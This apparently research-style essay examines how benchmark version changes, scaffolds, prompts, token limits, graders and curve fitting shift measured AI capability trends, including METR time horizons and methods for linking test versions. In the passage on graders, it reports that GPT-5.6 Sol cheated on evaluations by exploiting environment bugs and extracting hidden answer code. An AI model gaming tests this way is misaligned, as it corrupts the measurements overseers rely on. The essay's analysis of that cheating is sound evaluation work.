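| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

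Both versions of GPT-4 moved down and all five models from 2025 moved up, so the trend became steeper.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the earliest models' TH1 estimates |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days under TH1 and 131 days under TH1.1, which is 21% shorter. METR describes this as progress that is "20% more rapid", but the growth rate is the inverse of the doubling time, so growth is 26% faster (165/131 = 1.26). Horizons grew 4.6-fold per year under TH1 and 6.9-fold under TH1.1.

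METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect "a slightly different underlying trend in time horizon". At least one reader took the update as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", says the most relevant news is that METR's estimates of progress "have gotten a lot faster". But TH1 already implied tenfold growth a year for models since 2024. The choice of years affects the doubling time at least as much as the choice of version does, and anyone who compares the old figure of 7 months with the newest one is changing both at once.

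The differences in doubling time are large enough to matter to a forecaster. If the horizon was 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a year later it would be about 19 hours at a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours at 131 days, and more than 90 hours at 89 days.

### The same two models with two doubling times

OpenAI released GPT-4 1106 and GPT-5 about 640 days apart. Under TH1, the horizon grew from 8.5 to 138 minutes, a factor of 16.2. That is log₂(16.2) = 4.0 doublings, or one every 159 days. Under TH1.1, it grew from 3.6 to 214 minutes, a factor of 59.4. That is 5.9 doublings, or one every 109 days.

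Neither model changed, and about two thirds of the extra 1.9 doublings come from the lower estimate for GPT-4. Readers will probably attribute the steeper line to the newer model, though.

This pair is an extreme case because GPT-4 1106 fell the most and GPT-5 rose the most. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, the implied doubling time barely changes, from 115 days to 113. A version change can distort one part of a trend while barely affecting another.

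The confidence intervals are wide enough that the whole shift could be due to chance. If the errors for the two OpenAI models are independent, the 95% range for their doubling time is roughly 117 to 247 days under TH1 and 87 to 146 under TH1.1, which overlap. In a separate note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors warns against reading horizons as precise and writes that the "true" value for Opus 4.5 could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

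But as METR points out, the intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 have many tasks in common. Estimates from overlapping suites should agree more closely than the intervals suggest, so a shift inside the interval can still be a systematic effect of the new version. GPT-4 1106's new estimate of 3.6 minutes falls below its old interval. For models since 2023, the new doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's interval, as METR notes, but the old doubling time of 165 days is outside TH1.1's.

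### New tasks or new software

METR changed the tasks and the software together, so it ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software to separate the two effects. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes. The last row gives the doubling time, calculated using the 338 days between the releases of GPT-4o and o3.

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
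|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 | 101 days | 91 days | 79 days | 74 days |

Switching only the software shortens the doubling time by 5 to 10 days, and switching only the tasks shortens it by 17 to 22 days. The last two doubling times could be off by a few days, because METR rounded the horizons on the new tasks to whole minutes. The pattern supports METR's view that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the change.

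The share is small but not zero. When METR compared the models' scores task by task on the old suite, GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better in Vivaria, possibly because its scaffold suited them. GPT-4o lost a larger fraction of its horizon than o3 did in the move away from Vivaria, which made the slope between them steeper. METR also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in both programs. Sonnet's horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus's from 289 to 270, and neither change is remarkable given their intervals.

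The comparison doesn't include the 2023 versions of GPT-4, whose estimates fell the most. But according to a footnote, METR ran GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks in Vivaria, the old software, before the model went out of service, so the new software can't have caused its 35% drop.

### A trend stitched from two versions

METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new version, TH1.1. For the trend since 2019, it kept their TH1 estimates and used TH1.1 for later models. The combined trend has almost exactly the same doubling time as the original. Because both trends use the same estimates for the earliest models, this match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that the version makes little difference in the long run.

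A rough calculation with three models, using a horizon of 3 seconds for GPT-2, shows the effect of stitching. According to the note for METR, the long-run slope stays much the same for GPT-2 horizons between 0.5 and 3 seconds.

| Stretch | All points from TH1 | GPT-2 from TH1, later models from TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 0314 | 220 days | 243 days |
| GPT-4 0314 to GPT-5 | 188 days | 148 days |
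| Whole period | 207 days | 196 days |

GPT-4's lower estimate makes growth look slower before the join and faster after it. These effects partly cancel, so the overall doubling time hardly changes, but the speed-up after GPT-4 looks much larger. On TH1 alone, horizons grew 1.2 times as fast after GPT-4 as before it, compared with 1.6 times on the stitched series. METR did notice that the stitched points fit a straight line slightly less well.

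If GPT-2's horizon would also have fallen by 35% on the new version, the first stretch would return to 220 days, and the apparent slowness before GPT-4 would result from joining the two versions. This may be unlikely, because the new tasks all come from HCAST, METR's main set of software tasks, while the estimate for a model as weak as GPT-2 depends mostly on a separate set of very short tasks. Still, readers can't tell from a stitched chart alone whether a bend at the join is real.

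An analyst can avoid joining scores from two versions by dropping those from the old one, but this shortens the trend's history. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a break in the trend around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For the second version of the WeirdML benchmark, it had only about a year of data from before those models, so it had little statistical power to detect a break.

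### What METR disclosed about the change

METR gave readers most of what they need to see that the new version changed the trend. In its post, METR gives the number of tasks it added, removed and changed, shows the old and new estimates side by side, and reports the doubling times for the same years under both versions. It explains why some models are missing and discloses in a footnote that two models ran on the new tasks in the old software. METR published the data for both versions, and its results page still offers TH1 alongside TH1.1.

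However, the post doesn't separate the several causes of the change in doubling time. METR says that the two trends since 2023 use overlapping but not identical sets of models, but it doesn't report TH1's doubling time for the re-estimated models alone. Part of the drop from 165 to 131 days may therefore come from the choice of models. An outsider can check this with the published data.

The post also doesn't separate the effect of adding tasks from the effect of correcting them. Refitting both versions on only the unchanged tasks would help, if the data show which tasks those are. But most of the suite is private, so outsiders can't compare the old and new instructions to judge whether a correction made a task easier. It is also impossible to rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn.

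The lengths of the longest tasks are another weak point. Among tasks of 8 hours or more, METR had human times for 6 of 14 in TH1 but only 5 of 31 in TH1.1, and estimated the rest. The statistical interval at the top of the range is narrower in TH1.1, but it doesn't reflect the heavier reliance on estimates because the resampling behind it doesn't include errors in task length. The note for METR relays a colleague's warning that if those estimates are systematically too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

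Full disclosure wouldn't show which version has the right slope. METR says it updated its task pool without rigid selection criteria, so neither suite has a defined population of tasks that it should represent. In its March 2026 analysis, METR ranked the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of 2 in either direction.

### The suite of November 2026

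Models soon became too capable for TH1.1 to measure reliably as well, since none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

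That notice affects the slope of the trend as well as its level. The newest model is at the end of the trend line, where an error changes the slope most, and the suite measures that model worst.

On November 20, METR published results that include a new suite, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. METR judged some of the open-ended work against a quality bar. For example, it rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations.

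*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Whether this means that progress has sped up depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. It is faster than TH1.1's 131 days for models since 2023, slower than TH1.1's 89 days for models since 2024, and practically equal to TH1's 109 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America compares the update with an original plot on which horizons doubled every four months, but the plot that METR released in March 2025 had a doubling time of about seven months. The new pace is slightly faster than the one Newsroom America gives for the original plot, but nearly twice as fast as the one in the 2025 paper.

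The new level doesn't show which of the old doubling times forecast best. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a horizon of 40 hours, it is close to the 37 hours that a doubling time of 131 days would have predicted for November 2026. But that forecast was for TH1.1, and the updated suite adds far longer tasks, so the match doesn't show that 131 days was right.

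The slope depends heavily on how METR combined the old and new suites. It could have rerun older models on the new tasks, pooled all the tasks into one suite, or attached new points to the old line. METR's post has a methodology section, robustness checks, and appendices on task difficulty and horizon diagnostics. Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal explains how METR combined the suites, so readers who saw the 3.6-month figure in the press can't tell whether it comes from one suite or two.

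If the 3.6-month doubling time comes from a line that joins results from two suites, a small mismatch between the suites would be enough to change it noticeably. Suppose the trend covers one year, and TH2 gives the same model a horizon 25% longer than TH1.1 does. The horizon would double 3.3 times in that year, but 0.3 of those doublings would come from the change of suite. Without them, the doubling time would be 4.0 months. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1, so a 25% mismatch wouldn't be unusual.

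Human times are another source of mismatch. Faisal reports that those in the new suite are mostly estimates. Measuring them would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's March analysis found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of 4 of a task's true length. Random errors of that size partly average out over many tasks, but consistently overestimating the longest tasks would still lengthen the horizons, most of all for the newest models. The doubling time may be less sensitive to these errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that it changed by less than 10% under various treatments of the human times, while the horizons themselves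 changed much more.

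## Changes in prompts, tools, budgets and scoring

A score can also change even if the tasks stay the same, when the evaluator changes the prompt, the scaffold or another part of the protocol. This protocol drift can change the slope of a trend, and so can a fixed protocol that suits some models better than others.

### Prompts, worked examples and attempts

Worked examples and prompts to reason step by step usually raise scores, and early comparisons often prompted models differently. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI reported GSM8K scores of 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Both models were given five worked examples, but only GPT-4's examples spelled out the reasoning. The 35-point gain therefore includes the effect of a better prompt.

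Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 set the model's 90.0% on MMLU against 86.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had given one answer per question after five examples. Gemini had written 32 chains of reasoning per question, and Google took the majority answer if enough of them agreed. Google's technical report also had the matching figures:

| | Five examples, one answer | 32 chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
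| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

Gemini leads GPT-4 by 2.7 points under the more elaborate method and trails it by 2.7 under the simpler one. The more elaborate method added 6.3 points to Gemini's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's, so no single correction could convert scores from one method to the other.

Prompt wording matters less for recent models on simple questions. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. In a separate comparison of models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores closely matched those from its independent runs.

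Allowing more attempts raises a score when one success is enough, but the gain is smaller if the model tends to succeed or fail consistently on the same tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate is therefore around 50%, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would raise that to about 67%. If every attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would raise it to 98%.

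### Scaffolds and tools

On tasks for agents, the scaffold usually matters more than any other part of the setup. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified shifts the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Among models that appear with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold is 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, and its scores range from 33.6% to 63.4%. By comparison, the top thirty entries are all within 8.8 points of each other.

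Even a named scaffold can change over time. Three entries pairing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold called epam-ai-run, submitted on different dates, scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. A reader who saw only the scaffold and model names could not explain the 23-point range.

The choice of scaffold can also change the measured gain between two model generations. The epam-ai-run scaffold solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. The gain from the older model to the newer one is therefore 44 tasks, or 8.8 percentage points, larger with SWE-agent. These are leaderboard entries rather than a controlled experiment, so part of the difference may come from how much work each team put in.

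*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, lists scores of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, depending on the scaffold. The gain from the older model to the newer ones is 39.6 points when comparing their lowest scores and 24.0 points when comparing their highest. Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold, which would make progress look faster with a poor one. But the range for the Opus models could also be narrower because the survey lists fewer scaffolds for them and because scores near the top have less room to vary.

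Equal scores don't show that a scaffold makes no difference. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 82.1% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, with each of two scaffolds. The outcomes differ on 12 of the 39 tasks, so with each scaffold the model must have solved six tasks that it failed with the other.

### Token limits, hardware and hosting

Raising a token limit helps only if the model was hitting it. When METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's token limit in one scaffold from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the new ExploitBench roughly doubled when it ran into fewer limits. If newer models work for longer before they finish, a limit that older models rarely reached can lower newer models' scores and flatten the trend.

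Time and memory limits also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended hardware limits to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than under strict enforcement. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut the share of runs that failed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits added almost 4 more points because the agent could install large software packages or run memory-intensive tests.

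Some models begin a task by installing such packages and others write leaner code, so a memory limit lowers some models' scores more than others. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of under 3 points on agent benchmarks until the configurations are known to match.

Scores for open models also vary with the company hosting the model. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces a chart in which gpt-oss-120B has a median score of 93.3% on a mathematics competition with most hosts but 80.0% with Amazon. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or returned errors, and one that ignored the requested reasoning effort. Hosts served GLM-4.6, a newer model, noticeably worse than established models. An evaluator who tests an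 open model in its first days may therefore score it too low, making recent progress look slower than it is until someone reruns the test.

### Graders and runs in which the model cheats

A stricter grader lowers scores. On SWE-bench, code only has to pass the tests, but a project's maintainers also consider whether they would want to keep it. METR (2026) had maintainers review solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, including some from five models released between 2024 and 2025, and found that they would reject many that had passed. Scores are therefore too high if a reader takes a pass to mean usable code, and the trend is also wrong if the share of rejected passes changes between model generations.

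Epoch AI notes that the choice of grading model can have a sizable effect on scores. Snorkel AI (2026) switched its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, to a panel of model graders in July to reduce variation in verdicts. Scores from before and after the switch come from different graders, even if the tasks are identical.

The largest effect of a scoring rule in 2026 came from how METR treated cheating. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

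| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that amounts to 20 months of progress.

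Counting a cheating run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids that assumption, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The usual rule also affects models unequally. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold, so it lost more from the rule than its predecessors did.

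METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable in a risk assessment, but it means the conclusion can't be used as evidence for the trend.

### Epoch AI's new scaffold

On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI changed the scaffold, environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified runs all at once, raised the version number to 2.0.0 and retested key models. Scores improved "significantly", according to its change log, but the log includes no before-and-after figures, so readers can't tell how much the upgrade changed each model's score or whether it helped older and newer models equally. Since scaffolds alone can make a difference of 11 to 15%, the jump could easily be as large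 as the gain from one model release to the next.

Epoch AI's default chart shows only results from version 2.0.0 onward. This keeps the upgrade from appearing as progress, but it also drops models that nobody reran. Anyone who copied older scores from the chart in January and added new ones in March would have combined results from both setups in one trend line.

Epoch AI uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. This has little effect on its scores. Leaving out the same tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another SWE-bench leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The omission could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all of the 484 tasks and none of the 16, but models on that leaderboard have solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

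Developers have left out different numbers of tasks. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. GPT-5's published score of 74.9% means it solved about 357 tasks, so its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. The later rise to 80.9% looks like 6 points but could be anywhere from 4.8 to 9.4. The true rise is probably close to 6 points, since GPT-5 would be unlikely to solve all or none of the 23 omitted tasks.

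### METR's correction to its fitted curve

Statistical analysis can move a trend after all the runs are finished. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves behind its time horizons. METR meant to choose the horizon h and the steepness β under which the observed successes and failures were most likely. Its software instead maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

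The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term is a regularization penalty, which analysts use to keep a model from fitting noise in a small dataset. This penalty pulled β toward zero, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR has since set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones because all the models take the same tasks. A strong model succeeds on most of them, so its 50% point is at the long end, where there is little data, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most tasks, so its 50% point is at the short end, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a shorter length.

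As a simplified example of the effect's size, suppose the data determine each model's success rate on two-hour tasks, and the penalty reduces β from 0.8 to 0.72.

| Success on two-hour tasks | Horizon without penalty | Horizon with penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.3 hours | 13.7 hours | +21% |
| 50% | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 0% |
| 20% | 21.2 minutes | 17.5 minutes | −18% |

METR's correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

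The slope changed much less than that level did. GPT-4 1106 and Opus 4.6 were released about 820 days apart. If GPT-4's horizon stays at 3.6 minutes, the doubling time between the two models rises from about 104 days to 108. The change is small because a 17% error in the newest point is about a quarter of a doubling, and the horizon doubled nearly eight times over the whole period. Over a single year at the same pace, the same error would have lengthened the doubling time by 8 or 9 days.

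Correcting the penalty didn't remove the sensitivity to analysis choices. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. The same change didn't substantially reduce any other model's horizon.

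Using other reasonable curves reduces recent models' time horizons by up to 35%, and capping all task lengths at 8 hours reduces them by 10 to 15%. Earlier models' horizons change less, so most of these choices would make the trend somewhat flatter. In METR's tests on held-out tasks, the most accurate version used the same curve steepness for every model.

### One setup for all models or the best for each

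Evaluators disagree about which setup to use when models have different strengths. Epoch AI argues that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, and that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. But it considers leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code necessary for assessing the frontier of capability.

A standard scaffold can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to use other tools. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two to each other. In their data, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, though the researchers can't show that joint training is the reason. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports higher scores for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex than in a scaffold with only a command line.

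METR's February 2026 test found no such advantage. With Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code to ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. With GPT-5, it compared Codex to Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was significant. Horizon estimates have wide confidence intervals, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. The tasks may also have suited Claude Code and Codex badly, because both products were built for work with a person present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply.

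METR's usual practice falls between the two positions. It picks a scaffold for each model using a small set of development tasks, then runs the model on a separate test set. The scaffold can differ between models, but the procedure for choosing it stays the same. Because the tasks are separate, tuning on the development set doesn't directly fit the scaffold to the test. Epoch AI makes a smaller concession to differences between models by including both Anthropic-style and OpenAI-style editing tools in its standard scaffold.

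Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured what is at stake in the choice, using 22 agent benchmarks. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1 and shows how far a ranking reflects lasting differences. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. More tasks would raise the second range by at most about 0.10. With unlimited tasks, the reliability on one benchmark is

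V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, W is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.67 and nine give 0.90. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't enter the formula, for the same reason that a constant error doesn't change a slope.

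A trend from one fixed scaffold is evidence about models in that scaffold and may not carry over to others. A trend from each model's best product is good evidence about what people could use at the time, but it mixes improvements in the model with improvements in the engineering around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecast that kept the two apart by tracking low and high elicitation separately, where elicitation is the effort put into getting the best from a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

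### Scores together with costs

The best setup often costs more, so part of a trend may come from higher spending. But Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which a specialized scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch lowers the price as much as roughly two years of progress would.

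Suppose an evaluator tests two generations both ways and records the average cost per task.

| | Standard scaffold | Best product for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% at $1 | 58% at $2 |
| Newer model | 60% at $1 | 72% at $8 |

A researcher who wants to know how much the model improved with the same tools would use the 10-point gain in the standard scaffold. A company that will pay for the best available result gains 14 points, but at four times the price. A company with a fixed budget gains 8 points if the newer model's product scores 66% when limited to $2 per task. An announcement that compared the older model's 50% with the newer one's 72% would report a 22-point gain, which applies to none of these cases.

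METR (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce a curve of score against spending to one number. An evaluator can report the score at which more spending stops helping, which works only if the curve levels off, or fix a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. If the newer model in the example reached 58% for 50 cents, the price of that performance would have fallen by three quarters. This second measure is undefined for a model that can't reach the target at any price.

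Reporting cost helps readers compare models even when their scores are equal. On Snorkel AI's July leaderboard, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score 34.7%, but the first two ran at "high" effort and Sol at "xhigh". Each developer defines its own effort levels, so readers can't tell from the labels alone which model used more computation. The leaderboard therefore also plots scores against average cost per task.

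Older results often lack comparable cost data. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for the costs of its runs so he could plot them against release dates, METR explained that the comparison wasn't that simple. Prices also change after a test, so token counts are more useful than dollar amounts for recalculating costs later.

For forecasts of how far AI will speed up AI research, the relevant comparison is between the cost of AI agents and the cost of people. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. It tried the idea on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. On this measure, an agent hasn't advanced if it gets better results only by spending more than people would need for the same improvement.

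## Methods for joining scores across versions

Scores from before and after a change of version or protocol belong on one trend line only if there is a way to connect them. The simplest way is a bridging run, in which an evaluator tests the same model on both versions.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | |
| Model B | 71 | 64 |
| Model C | | 75 |

Model B scores 71 on version 1 but 64 on version 2, a drop of 7 points, so C's 75 on version 2 should be compared with B's 64. The gains are then 9 points from A to B and 11 from B to C. Plotting each model's first score (62, 71 and 75) gives gains of 9 and 4 points instead, which makes progress appear to slow.

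These numbers don't show that progress sped up, either. If each version has 500 tasks, each gain has a standard error of about 2 points, even when the analyst compares the models task by task. The gains differ by 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 3 points.

The 9 and the 11 are comparable only if several conditions hold. B must be the same model in both runs, under the same protocol, or the 7-point drop will include the effect of an update or a new scaffold. The versions must test the same mix of skills. Contamination and ceilings must affect both gains about equally. A point on version 2 must also stand for as much ability as a point on version 1, which is the hardest condition to check. If most of version 2's tasks are just beyond B's reach, a slightly more capable model will solve many of them.

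A single bridging model is weak evidence because anything unusual about that model can distort the result. If B had memorized enough of version 1 to gain 4 points there, the real gains would be 5 and 11. The choice of bridge can matter a lot. When Cognition ran six models on both versions of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on the new version, while SWE-2 scored 26 points lower. METR's re-estimated horizons changed by between −57% and +55%.

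An evaluator who uses several bridging models, both weak and strong, can see whether the shift is the same across the capability range. If A is still available, it's better still to also run A on version 2, because then all three models have scores on the same version.

### Common questions and the 1986 reading scores

Educational testers call this problem "linking" and have two main ways to solve it. They can give both tests to the same people, which is the equivalent of a bridging run, or they can give different people tests that share some questions. If this year's pupils score 65% on the shared questions and last year's scored 60%, the tester attributes those 5 points to the pupils and any further difference in total scores to the other questions.

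Schools mostly rely on shared questions to join scores across versions, because each year brings new pupils, and people who take two tests in a row get tired or learn from the first. An AI model can start each test afresh. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a critique of AI progress measures, lists this as one way AI data could in principle be better than data on people.

Shared questions can link scores from two tests only if they are equally hard in both. This assumption failed in 1986 in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what pupils know. Reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have dropped since 1984 by more than two years of changes in schooling could plausibly explain.

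In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), Beaton and Zwick investigated the drop in reading scores between 1984 and 1986. The two assessments had many questions in common, but in 1986 the questions appeared in different booklets, in a different order and with different time limits. In 1988, the testers gave the 1984 and 1986 versions to comparable random groups of pupils. Much of the supposed decline came from the changes in the test. Beaton and Zwick concluded that a test used to measure change should stay the same.

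Unchanged tasks aren't enough to link two versions of an AI benchmark if the scaffold or time limit has changed. NAEP later ran a separate long-term trend assessment, with stable questions and procedures, alongside a main assessment that it could update. A benchmark's maintainers could do the same by keeping a private, frozen set of tasks and running every new model on it.

### The item-response formula

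A bridging run compares total scores. Item response theory, the standard statistical approach in educational testing, instead estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is:

P = σ(α(θ − δ))

Here P is the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly, and σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses for its time horizons. The other symbols are

- θ, the test-taker's ability;
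- δ, the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%;
- α, the question's discrimination, or how sharply it "distinguishes between individuals near a given ability level".

When α is 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% of the time if its ability is two units above. When α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time.

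The analyst estimates all of these values together by finding the set that best reproduces the results. Two models' abilities can then be placed on the same scale even if the models answered no questions in common, as long as other models or questions connect them. METR's method is similar, but it defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time people take to complete it, and it uses a slope for each model instead of each task.

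The formula also shows the problem with relying on B alone. Suppose each version behaves like one large question, and version 1 has a discrimination of 1. The ability gained from A to B is then the change in log-odds, ln(71/29) − ln(62/38) = 0.41. The same calculation from B to C gives 0.52, but the analyst must divide this by version 2's discrimination.

| Discrimination of version 2 | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
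|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 1.29 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Progress speeds up in the first row, stays constant in the second and slows in the third, although the scores are the same in all three. B's score on version 2 gives one equation, α₂(θ_B − δ₂) = 0.58, with two unknowns. A second bridging model with a different ability would give a second equation.

Versions of a benchmark can differ widely in discrimination. On FrontierCode, the gap in log-odds between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon is three times as large on the new version as on the old one. But SWE-2 scored between those two models on the old version and below both on the new one. No values of difficulty and discrimination can reproduce that change in order, so a scale that gives each model a single ability value will be wrong about at least one of the three models.

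### Which questions a score is about

An analyst who joins scores from two benchmark versions assumes that both versions sample the same kind of task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, makes this assumption explicit. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score a model would get on all questions of that kind. A trend that crosses versions needs generalized accuracy because the fixed set of questions changes between versions.

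Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error than accuracy on the benchmark itself, so two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which resemble the item-response formula but treat question difficulties as random draws from a population. In tests with 22 models and three benchmarks, this gave smaller margins of error than simple averaging. The gain depends on extra assumptions, some of which can be checked using the method.

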